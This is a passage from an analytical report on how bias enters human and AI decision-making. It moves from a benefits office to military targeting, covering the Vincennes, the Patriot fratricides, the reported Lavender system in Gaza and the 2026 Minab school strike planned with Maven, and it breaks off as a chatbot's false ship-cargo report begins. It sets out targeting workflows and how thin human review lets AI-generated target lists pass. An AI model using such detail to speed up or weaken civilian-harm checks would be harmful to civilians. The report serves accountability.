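An inquiry looking for a faulty part would probably blame the caseworker for not phoning the employer. The table suggests that call was unlikely because the caseworker had ten minutes and had received no earlier appeal result showing that the payroll record could be wrong.

Leveson also distinguishes four ways control can go wrong, all of which could happen in the office. Someone may fail to take a necessary action, such as phoning the employer. Someone may take a harmful action, such as refusing the claim. An action may come at the wrong time, for example if the database records the end of the job a week after the refusal. Or an action may stop too soon or last too long, like a check that was reasonable for three days but continues for three weeks.

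The analysis points to several possible repairs. The screen could show the date of the payroll record, staff could phone the employer before relying on an old record, and the office could send appeal results to the caseworker and the manager. But the table doesn't show how many wrong refusals each repair would prevent. The office would have to check a random sample of refusals with employers to find out whether old payroll records cause 5% or 50% of the wrong refusals.

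Comparing the caseworker with the model could have missed the problem. If the office had checked their answers against the payroll database, it would have marked both as correct on this claim.

### Simple formulas often beat experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. The rules usually did at least as well, and many later comparisons have found that such rules often beat experts. These comparisons produced useful answers without analysing the surrounding organisation.

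Formulas have the large advantage of being consistent. Suppose a formula's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with actual outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An expert gives the same facts the same weights on average, but varies from day to day, so the expert's judgements have a correlation of 0.8 with the formula's scores. If the variation is random, the expert's judgements have a correlation of only 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 with the outcomes. The formula therefore predicts better from the same information.

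The expert can match the formula's accuracy if their departures from it contain real information. In this example, those departures have a weight of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 in the expert's judgement. They would need a correlation of 0.1 with the outcomes, because 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30. The expert could achieve this by knowing something important that the formula leaves out, but not if the departures only reflect changes in mood.

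Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, discuss modern versions of this argument, such as Cass Sunstein's claim that algorithms eliminate "noise", or unwanted variation in judgements. They reply that machines cannot make the moral and emotional judgements that decisions about people require. Their reply is good when a judge is choosing a sentence, because a sentence has several purposes. It is much weaker when a judge is predicting whether a defendant will come to court next month, because emotion may only make the prediction less consistent.

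Przegalinska, in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, warns against comparing AI with an idealised version of human organisations, because real ones have their own prejudices and office politics. The essay cites a study by Dressel and Farid in which untrained people predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a risk assessment tool used in American courts. Direct comparisons therefore do not always favour the algorithm, but advocates of analysing the whole system have to accept the results when they do.

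These comparisons leave out how the organisation uses a prediction. Someone chose the outcome to predict, collected the records and decided what a high score would lead to. Even a formula that perfectly predicted mismatches with the payroll database would still have flagged the cleaner.

### If the AI is better, why keep a person?

Adding a person to a process can make it less accurate, as it did with most of the bail judges and with the doctors judging the risk of bleeding. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

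Bainbridge's own argument strengthens this objection. If an organisation installs a computer because people cannot make a decision well enough, those people are poorly placed to judge whether the computer has made it well. They can only check whether its decisions seem acceptable in general, so a caseworker's signature on every file may achieve very little.

Analysing the whole system does not require assuming that a caseworker must sign off every claim. Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 1,000 simple claims, and caseworkers who spend ten minutes reviewing each claim raise the number to 30. Without these reviews, the office would make ten fewer errors and save about 167 hours, enough for 333 half-hour phone calls to claimants whose records look out of date.

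Before removing the caseworkers, however, the office should find out what else they do. They may explain decisions to claimants, hear objections or notice a kind of hardship that no field on the form covers. An accuracy test would not measure any of this. Somebody also has to notice when the model stops working well, which may be difficult. Bainbridge warns that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

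### Who is responsible when "the system did it"?

If the whole system causes every outcome, each person in it can blame the system. The two officials who misled others about Robodebt could use that defence, even though they did so intentionally.

Chen and Metcalf argue that a socio-technical view extends responsibility. Developers remain accountable after they release a product, and the organisations that use it and the regulators that oversee it are accountable too. But extending responsibility can weaken it if each organisation assumes another has checked for bias.

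A STAMP analysis can connect each safety limit with the people who had the power to enforce it, and the analyst can then ask whether each of them had the information, time and authority to act differently. In the benefits office, the caseworker had little of any of these, while a manager who had seen 50 successful appeals and kept the ten-minute limit had all three. The analysis protects the caseworker from becoming a moral crumple zone without excusing everybody else. It does not settle who should pay compensation or lose their job, which depends on law and on moral judgements about fault.

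### Explaining anything after the event

An analyst who looks for tight deadlines and missing feedback after an accident will usually find them, because most offices have both, including those that have never had a serious accident. Finding them therefore does little to explain why the accident occurred.

In Trist's history, for example, managers twice stopped the mining projects, and Trist suggests that unconscious envy of the innovators was partly to blame. It is hard to imagine what evidence could refute this. Trist also gives ordinary reasons that a historian could check against the board's records, such as the board's fear of losing power and its doubts about a new coal-cutting machine.

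In discussing critics of AI, Przegalinska similarly argues that failures show what a better design needs but cannot prove a general theory about the technology. The same limit applies to the socio-technical case. Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal are famous because they went badly wrong, so they cannot show how often similar arrangements work well.

Analysts can meet this objection by making predictions in advance and testing them. Until they do, the causes listed in the STAMP table are only plausible. For example, analysts might predict that showing the date of each payroll record will reduce wrong refusals among people who have just lost a job, but not among people in steady work. The office could then show the date on a random half of its files and check the refusals in both halves with employers. If wrong refusals fell equally for everyone, or did not fall at all, the explanation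 would be wrong or incomplete.

### When to compare person and machine directly

A direct comparison is appropriate when the task is narrow, the correct answer soon becomes known, and the decision does not affect which answers the organisation sees. For example, if software makes fewer mistakes than clerks when reading figures from the same scanned payslips, the office has a strong reason to use it. Direct comparisons are also useful for choosing between two models that would do the same job, or for rejecting a model that performs worse than a simple rule.

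Decisions about fraud, bail or child protection seldom meet these conditions, because of selective labels. The institution can still compare whole arrangements, as the Colorado trial of risk scores did. Yasseri and colleagues argue that whether people and AI complement each other depends on how an organisation divides the work and arranges reliance and responsibility. A trial can vary these arrangements while keeping the same staff and model.

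The results may apply only where the trial took place. Selbst and colleagues use the term "portability trap" for the mistake of assuming that a solution designed for one social setting will work in another, and they warn that even two courts may differ too much for a solution to transfer. Similarly, in the 1970s, one group of miners in an American coal mine got good results under the self-managing system, but the miners left out of the experiment resented the group's privileges. The dispute split the union, and the system did not spread to the rest of the mine.

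## Where does bias enter when armed forces use AI to choose targets?

Armed forces usually divide targeting among intelligence analysts who propose targets, lawyers who review them, commanders who approve them, and aircrews or gunners who attack them. Software now helps with many of these steps. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) cites an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90% of the work of targeting, so a biased intelligence record can determine much of the outcome before a commander sees the record.

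Most of this software is decision support, unlike autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them. Bruun and Bo, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, point out that a decision support system's mistakes harm people only if its users act on them.

### The targeting cycle

A simplified targeting cycle has six stages, though forces name and divide them differently. Militaries publish little about the tools they use, so the last column lists uses of AI that researchers and journalists have described. A given force may not use AI in all of these ways.

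| Stage | What people decide | What AI tools can do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting objectives | What the force wants to achieve | Simulate how an enemy might respond |
| Finding and nominating targets | Which people, buildings or equipment to propose | Search video, images, calls and phone records; score people |
| Legal and collateral damage review | Whether an attack would be lawful | Estimate how many civilians are nearby |
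| Approval | Whether to attack | Rank targets and suggest weapons |
| Strike | When to fire, or whether to stop | Track the target and report changes |
| Assessment | What the attack achieved | Process drone and satellite images of the result |

Bias can begin with the objective. Suppose commanders trying to stop rocket fire tell analysts to search the three districts where they expect to find launchers. The analysts will find all their targets in those districts because they looked nowhere else, just as arrest records reflect where police patrol. Blanchard and Bruun (2024) add in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* that prejudice in a society can influence which military AI systems a state builds and whom it uses them against.

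The American programme Project Maven, which US forces later used in the Iran war, began in 2017 as a way to process drone video that people had been analysing by hand. When image recognition is used to search for targets, it can fail in places unlike those in its training pictures. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of software that learns what a church looks like from Western architecture and so could fail to recognise protected buildings elsewhere.

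Nominating people as targets is harder, especially when fighters wear no uniform, because analysts or software must then infer who is a fighter from behaviour. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, the US National Security Agency's Skynet program reportedly used phone records from Pakistan to score how likely people were to be couriers for terrorist groups. Bruun and Bo warn that such clues can mislead. A system might treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of an enemy, though migrant workers use them too.

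Low base rates make this worse, as they do with fraud flags. If 30,000 of a million adults belong to an armed group, software that wrongly flags 1% of the others will still list 9,700 non-members.

Analysts have also sometimes assumed that men of fighting age in certain places are lawful targets. A model can learn this assumption from its labels. Suppose analysts record 500 people near rocket launch sites, including 200 men of fighting age, and label all 200 as fighters when only 50 are. A model that picks out men of fighting age will match every label, so it will get a perfect score when tested against them, even though three-quarters of the men it picks are civilians.

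In the legal review, an undercount of civilians can make an unlawful attack look acceptable. Suppose software estimates the number of people in a building by doubling the number of active phones, because the city has two people per phone on average. In a poor district where four people share each phone, ten phones mean 40 people, but the software's estimate is 20. Bruun and Bo write that software may also fail to detect wheelchair users if its training data includes too few of them.

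Commanders can approve a target on weak evidence because it appears stronger than it is. If three reports name the same man, a commander may count three confirmations when all three repeat one intercepted call. The facts may also change before the strike. If a family moves into the building after the review, someone has to notice and stop the attack. People are less likely to stop it if doing so takes extra paperwork, as with overriding a fraud flag.

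After a strike, analysts often have to judge from the air who died. Suppose 100 strikes kill 300 people: 120 fighters, 130 civilian men, and 50 women and children. If the analysts count every dead man as an enemy, they will record 250 enemy deaths, or 83%, when the true share is 40%. If developers then train the next model on these records, it will learn to associate the civilian men's habits with fighters.

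### What the law requires

International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, imposes three main duties on those who plan or decide on an attack:

- Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives, and never aiming at civilians or civilian buildings.
- Precautions means doing everything feasible to verify the target, and taking constant care to spare civilians.
- Proportionality means not attacking if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

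The law judges commanders by what they could reasonably expect beforehand, so an attack that kills civilians can be lawful, and an attack that kills none can still break the law if nobody tried to verify the target.

Bruun and Bo argue that the law may require armed forces to reduce bias in military AI, because a force that relies on crude profiles of the enemy, or on software that overlooks some civilians, may fail in its legal duties. States have not yet settled what this requires in practice. The law also forbids a warring party to discriminate by race, religion or sex against people in its power, but experts disagree on whether this ban covers the choice of targets.

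Mistakes about who is a fighter also distort judgements of proportionality. Suppose a commander accepts five civilian deaths for each fighter killed, and 100 strikes each kill the intended target and five bystanders. If 90 of the targets really are fighters, 510 civilians die, or about 5.7 per fighter. If only 50 are fighters, 550 civilians die, or 11 per fighter. The commander would then be exceeding the limit more than twofold, even though each strike appeared to be within it.

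### USS Vincennes and the climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's data recordings with the crew's memories. The recordings show an airliner climbing steadily along a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian code, but several of the crew remembered a fighter descending towards them.

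The ship's combat system, Aegis, could not tell what type of aircraft it was tracking. It displayed the correct altitude and code, and people had to interpret them. Kahn and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the system had identified the aircraft as civilian. An operator initially classified the aircraft as unknown and assumed it was an enemy.

The crew's mistake probably began with a device that requests identification codes from aircraft. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that served both civilian and military aircraft, but the device did not follow it automatically. For almost 90 seconds it kept querying the area near the airfield, where a military aircraft on the ground probably replied. The reply contained a code that the crew associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. The operator announced an F-14, and someone labelled the airliner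 as one on the ship's main display.

When the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was losing altitude, though his own screen showed it climbing through 11,000 feet. The officer advising the captain on air defence repeated the reports without checking the screen in front of him. Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer's mistake was a case of "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a threat unconsciously distorts information to fit it.

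Fogarty also offered the simpler explanation that the petty officer may have confused distance with altitude, or read out distances that others heard as altitudes. At 12 nautical miles the airliner was at about 12,000 feet, so a countdown of miles could easily have sounded like a descent in thousands of feet.

The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and the captain had only about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. The large displays he relied on could not show altitude.

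The crew may also have neglected the base rate. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf, and the last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship had been five months earlier. One officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. But the crew had reasons to be suspicious. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, American intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and the aircraft did not respond to warnings. The captain of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat, but it was not heading for his ship.

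Fogarty concluded that the captain of the Vincennes might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's system. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought that the last of the crew's false altitude reports "may have been pivotal". But Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the reports were unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. The recordings leave little doubt that the crew misreported the altitude, but they cannot show what the captain would have done with correct reports. The US Department of Defense, which found no negligence, was judging its own forces and did not have the airliner's flight recorder.

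### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The error was in rules that people had written, as in Robodebt, and not in machine learning.

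A board of inquiry listed eight factors in the loss of the Tornado in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The programmers had based the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide, instead of those that Iraq might have used, and the criteria were so broad that a Tornado descending to land could meet them. The aircraft's identification system also had a fault that its crew did not know about, so it did not reply when the battery queried it.

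The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers had a poor view of what else was in the air. They had about one minute to decide. Cadets in the West Point experiment could compare the AI's advice with a picture of the aircraft, but the Patriot crew saw only a radar symbol for a missile coming straight at them. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting would have seemed very dangerous to people who believed a missile was about to hit them.

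American investigators emphasised the aircraft's fault and, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules. The British board also found that the crew had complied with the rules, but it counted those rules among the causes.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, blamed part of the problem on a mismatch between the system and the war. Designers had made Patriot largely automatic so it could cope with heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq it faced nine enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. American crews fired on all nine missiles, and the software led them to shoot down two of the friendly aircraft. That was only about one friendly flight in 20,000, but 18% of their engagements. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, the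 same two mistakes would have been about 0.2% of engagements.

The crews trusted the software partly because of their training. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reviewed the incidents as part of the US Army's work on fitting equipment to its users. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the developers did not fully fix the problem and the trainers did not teach crews about it. The crews showed automation bias, but the organisation had encouraged them to react quickly and trust the system "without question". Hawley therefore warns against putting too much blame on the operators.

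The army had deployed Patriot to defend against missiles, and the Defense Science Board judged this defence a "substantial success" because none of the nine ballistic missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Official inquiries established most of the facts about the Vincennes and Patriot, but the evidence about Israel's use of AI in Gaza comes mainly from journalists' interviews with anonymous soldiers and officers. The Israeli military has acknowledged using Gospel, software that recommends targets such as tunnels and rocket launchers. In November 2023 it announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), a human analyst decides whether to pass each recommendation on to soldiers.

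In *Lavender*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the news site Local Call, Abraham (2024) alleged that a second system, also called Lavender, had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants with little human oversight. Abraham told Democracy Now! that Lavender's list included as many as 37,000 people and that another system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked them so that the military could attack them at home.

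Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes the investigation's report that officers did not have to examine the intelligence behind the target list. One source said staff typically spent about 20 seconds on each target, to make sure it was male. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* also cites the investigation's claim that the army had authorised more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a single commander.

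Sources told the Washington Post, in a December 2024 investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, that Lavender scored people on how likely they were to be militants. Analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a target. Before the war, they needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but the military reduced this to one when the war began. At times they only had to confirm that the target was male, and some poorly trained soldiers attacked without any confirmation.

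The Post also reported that the Israeli military had greatly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept. A former legal adviser to the military said that in 2014 the limit had been one civilian for a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights group that collects soldiers' testimonies, put the limit at about 15 for a low-level militant in the Gaza war. The New York Times reported a limit of 20. These figures are limits, so the average number of civilians killed per strike could have been much lower.

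The Israeli military told the Post that it was "off the mark" to claim that its use of AI endangers lives, and that the tools had "minimised collateral damage". It said that its assessments of expected civilian harm followed the law of armed conflict. An intelligence official said that an officer must approve every recommendation. This is consistent with the claim that some approvals were cursory, because an officer can approve a target in 20 seconds. The two investigations agree on several points, but their sources may overlap, and outsiders cannot check the accounts against the military's records.

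If the reports are right, bias entered in several ways. Sources told the Post that frequent changes of address or phone number raised a person's Lavender score. War forces many civilians to change both, so such changes become a less reliable sign as more people lose their homes. An internal audit also found that some of the military's language software misunderstood Arabic slang.

Checking that a target was male could correct very little of this, because it would remove women listed by mistake but not men. For example, if one in ten of 37,000 names were wrong and all the wrong names belonged to men, the check would catch none of the 3,700 errors.

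The rules for reviewing targets probably mattered more than the software's accuracy. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At five hours each, the 300 soldiers who the Post says staffed the target centre would need 51 days of 12-hour shifts with no other work. By choosing how much evidence to require, commanders chose how many of the software's errors would pass review, and the limit on civilian deaths determined how many bystanders might die with each target. These decisions would bias the outcome towards attacking even if Lavender's scores were perfectly accurate probabilities, because one in five people with a score of 80% would not be a militant.

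Senior commanders may also have been unable to judge the software. According to the Post, intelligence reports did not distinguish between findings from algorithms and those from human sources, so a commander who wanted to be more careful with the algorithms' findings would not have known which they were.

### Why the same advice would not have prevented all three

The Vincennes's captain might have held his fire if he had trusted the ship's computer more than his crew. The Patriot crews trusted their computer and killed three allied airmen. Teaching all crews to trust software more would have reduced the risk of the first disaster but increased the risk of the second kind. Teaching Gaza's analysts to be more sceptical would have achieved little if, as the reports suggest, their orders let them approve a target after confirming only that the person was male.

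The main bias was in a different place in each case. On the Vincennes it was in the crew's perception, though displays that hid the altitude contributed. In the Patriot batteries it was in the classification criteria, which training made the crews less likely to question. In Gaza it was reportedly in the rules commanders set for using uncertain predictions. Analysts who studied only the software would have found nothing wrong with most of the data on the Vincennes, and might have missed the most important decisions in Gaza.

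### The case for using AI to choose targets

Supporters argue that software can find enemy forces sooner. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that analysts once produced about 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the software produced 100 a day, the Post reports. Searching satellite images for signs of buried rockets took 30 minutes instead of a week. Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, argues that finding and removing an enemy's capabilities faster shortens the war and reduces casualties.

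The benefit to civilians depends on what the force does with the time it saves. If a lawyer works eight hours a day and spends an hour on each target, a force needs 13 lawyers to review 100 targets a day. One lawyer would have less than five minutes for each. Software that proposes targets faster can therefore weaken legal review without anyone deciding to weaken it.

Software can also combine more data than a person can. A man's phone records may look suspicious on their own, while his work schedule and drone footage show that he is an ambulance driver. Combining data could therefore remove people from a target list as well as add them. It could also reveal civilians near a target whom an analyst would miss. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* identifies points in the targeting cycle where technology could either limit or increase civilian deaths.

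People choosing targets without AI also make terrible mistakes, so the fair comparison is with their record. A force could test whether AI protects civilians by comparing the civilian deaths per fighter killed in similar attacks planned with and without the software. It would have to identify the dead individually, because if it counted every dead man as a fighter, the software that led to the most deaths of civilian men could appear the most accurate.

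## What happened in the Minab school strike and the false report on a Chinese ship?

On 28 February 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, US missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A military database still listed the school as part of a military base, and this years-old error passed through AI-enabled planning software without anyone correcting it. That spring, in the same war, a chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as parts for nuclear weapons. US forces had aircraft in the air before anyone checked the claim.

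Most of what the public knows about both incidents comes from anonymous officials who spoke to CNN and Bloomberg. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the school strike.

### The Maven Smart System

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, planned its strikes on Iran with the Maven Smart System. The American company Palantir makes the system, which grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 programme for analysing drone video. According to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation reprinted in the Los Angeles Times, Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, and commanders use it for everything from targeting to directing operations.

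In a Carnegie Endowment interview, the journalist Katrina Manson described the idea behind the system. A colonel on the Maven team wanted one digital map of the battlefield, with white dots that users could click on to get coordinates for targeting. Such a map is quick to use, but unless it shows dates, a dot based on a ten-year-old record looks the same as one based on yesterday's drone footage. Nobody has published what Central Command's staff saw when they clicked on the site at Minab.

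O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and 13,000 within a month. Maven supported almost all of the US strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters. In March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term status.

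The early evidence on Maven is not encouraging for supporters of AI targeting, who argue that it can protect civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm increased when the US introduced AI to its targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that the technology reduced it. The increase could have had other causes, such as a change in the number or type of strikes.

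### How a school stayed on a list of military sites

The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images and officials' accounts show when the site changed.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The school site and the military base are part of one compound |
| 2016–17 | Builders separate them with a fence, walls and new entrances |
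| 2018 | An image shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings |
| 2019 | A US analyst notes the changes in a system with no link to the main targeting database |
| 1 December 2025 | An image shows people in front of the school |
| 28 February 2026 | The school is still standing at 10.23 a.m., and two Tomahawk missiles hit it later that day |

The 2013 and 2016 images come from Straight Arrow News, and the last two from Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). The rest comes from the Los Angeles Times.

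Using an old target list biases a force's mistakes against civilians. If a listed military building becomes civilian, as the Minab school building did, the list still shows it as a target. If a civilian building becomes military, it won't be on the list, so the force will overlook it.

The order in which analysts updated the records made this worse. Aydogan (2026), summarising a July CNN report for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, writes that much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. Analysts had started with mobile and higher-threat sites and had not finished before the war began. That order makes sense for protecting American forces, because a missile launcher can move overnight, but it left fixed buildings until last, including any military building that had become a school.

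The reports disagree about what information the planners had. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) cites a March report by the New York Times that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a June report by the same newspaper that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. But images from 2019 should have shown the walls and probably the play markings, which were visible in 2018. Either the images were older than reported, or nobody recognised what they showed. A newer image would have helped in the first case but not necessarily in the second.

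### From the database to the missile

In late February, the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming attack that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The IRGC's navy was high on Central Command's list. The Minab site was still classified as an IRGC facility when staff loaded it into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day.

Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews traditionally all help assess a target. Officials told Bloomberg that staff once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and check them against an operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, staff used Maven to do much of this work in several minutes.

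Staff could have spent the hours saved looking at recent images of each site. But the officials said the order for a massive first day shortened the time for finalising targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

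### The cuts to civilian harm staff

The Pentagon had once employed people to look for civilians near potential targets. The Biden administration expanded this work after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021 because of a mistaken identification. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, describes the strategy that followed in 2022, which called for detailed planning before an attack, including real-time maps of where civilians were. About 200 people worked on it at one point.

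The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Central Command later refilled a few posts to help with the Iran campaign, according to Straight Arrow News.

No one on the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials told Bloomberg that this was partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory.

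The cuts would have mattered even if commanders had wanted the team's help. If it takes ten minutes to find a recent satellite image of a target and look for signs of civilian use, checking 1,000 targets takes about 167 hours. Ten people could finish in two or three working days, while one person would need about a month.

Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the previous year. They were talking about all US operations, so this does not establish that the team would have caught this error. Bloomberg's sources thought it unclear whether a review would have raised questions about Minab. But the team's usual checks included mapping the civilian surroundings, and such a map should include a school with a football pitch beside a military base.

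### How many people died

The published death tolls range from about 150 to more than 180.

| Who gives the figure | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, in the Los Angeles Times | more than 150 | at least 123 |
| Amnesty International, quoted by Straight Arrow News | 156 | 120 |
| Iranian state media, quoted in July by Aydogan | 182 | 168 |
| Iran's Press TV, quoted in November by Sputnik | 168 | 123 |

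The last figure comes from Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of an Iranian report. Iranian media had earlier counted 168 children and 14 teachers. Since 168 later appears as the total death toll, someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children. NDTV's *Will Find You* reports that Iran's embassy in South Africa still used the higher figure for children in a post it shared again in November. The other three sources put the number of children between 120 and 123, so the main disagreement is about how many adults died.

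### Three accounts of why nobody stopped the strike

Three people told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting systems had warnings that some Iranian records were outdated and needed review, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of them said that commanders did this for "expediency" and that it directly contributed to the strike on the school.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry put more emphasis on trust in software. They told Bloomberg in September that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies. Nobody has explained why the staff expected this.

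A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for supplying accurate data or spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed Maven had caused the error. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said people who use such tools often come to expect more than the contract promises. An earlier section described an invented office and supplier that each assumed the other had tested a model for bias. Something similar seems to have happened here with checks for outdated records.

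The three accounts could all be true. The commanders who approved the strikes may have seen warnings that the staff who prepared the target list did not. Or staff may have seen the warnings in the database and assumed that Maven would raise an alarm if any were serious. A clearer warning might have changed the behaviour of people who never saw one, but not of commanders who saw one and were in a hurry. The people who spoke to reporters may also have wanted to shift blame away from their own part of the process.

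Commanders may have become used to warnings that seldom indicated a real problem. If 500 of 1,000 records had a warning and five of those sites had become civilian, each warning would have had a 1% chance of indicating a civilian building. That is easy to dismiss on a busy day, but dismissing all 500 would have meant attacking five civilian buildings. By the threshold formula used earlier for fraud checks, attacking a flagged site rather than skipping it would make sense only if hitting a civilian building were less than 99 times as bad as sparing a military one. Commanders could also have had the sites checked. At ten minutes each, ten people could have checked all 500 in a little over eight hours.

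Whichever account is right, people made the decision to attack. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that AI independently chose the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans make the final decision on what to attack and when. That is probably accurate, but a person who approves a site labelled as an IRGC facility is relying on the label.

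In September a UN fact-finding mission found that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The non-binding finding concerns the legal duty to take precautions, which applies whether or not the attacker uses AI.

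### Would removing one failure have saved the school?

The table uses the four kinds of bias defined at the start of the report. The answers in the last column are judgements based on incomplete reporting.

| Failure | Kind of bias | Would removing it alone probably have prevented the strike? |
|---|---|---|
| The database listed the school as an IRGC facility | Data | Yes |
| The analyst's 2019 note never reached that database | System | Probably, if the note had changed the classification |
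| Analysts updated fixed sites last | System | Possibly, but they might still have run out of time |
| Commanders set aside warnings about old records | System, and perhaps cognitive | Probably, if they had ordered a check of the site |
| Staff expected Maven to flag stale data | Cognitive | Uncertain |
| The war plan allowed little time for each target | System | Uncertain |
| No civilian harm specialist reviewed the site | System | Possibly |

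Correcting the record is the surest remedy, because planners would then have had no reason to aim at the school. The children might still have been in danger, because the school shared a wall with a base that US forces attacked the same day. Planners would have had to know about the school to choose a safer time or weapon for that attack.

The commanders' decision is hard to classify. If they understood that the records might be wrong and went ahead because of the schedule, the bias came mostly from the schedule. If they thought old intelligence about a building was bound to be right, the bias was cognitive.

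Staff who expected Maven to flag stale data made an error of omission. Correcting that belief might not have been enough, because they would also have needed time to check 1,000 sites and some reason to think the checks were their job. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that searches for intelligence disqualifying a target, and it has already caught some anomalies, a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg. Such a check was therefore probably feasible before the war, but it would have saved the school only if commanders had taken its warnings more seriously than the warnings they reportedly set aside.

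The table lists no model bias because nobody has reported any. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what their programmers intended. The site was labelled as an IRGC naval facility and the order was to cripple the IRGC's navy, so recommending a strike on the first day was reasonable. A more accurate model given the same label would have made the same recommendation, perhaps with more confidence.

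More than one answer in the last column can be "probably", because each failure was a separate missed chance to stop the strike. These chances were less independent than they looked, because reviewers who rely on the same wrong record miss the same error, as Carol did in the invented fraud office. At Minab, many people handled the target, but apparently nobody involved in approving it compared the label with a recent picture of the place.

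### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story of the ship for CNN on 18 September. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises their account, which has five stages:

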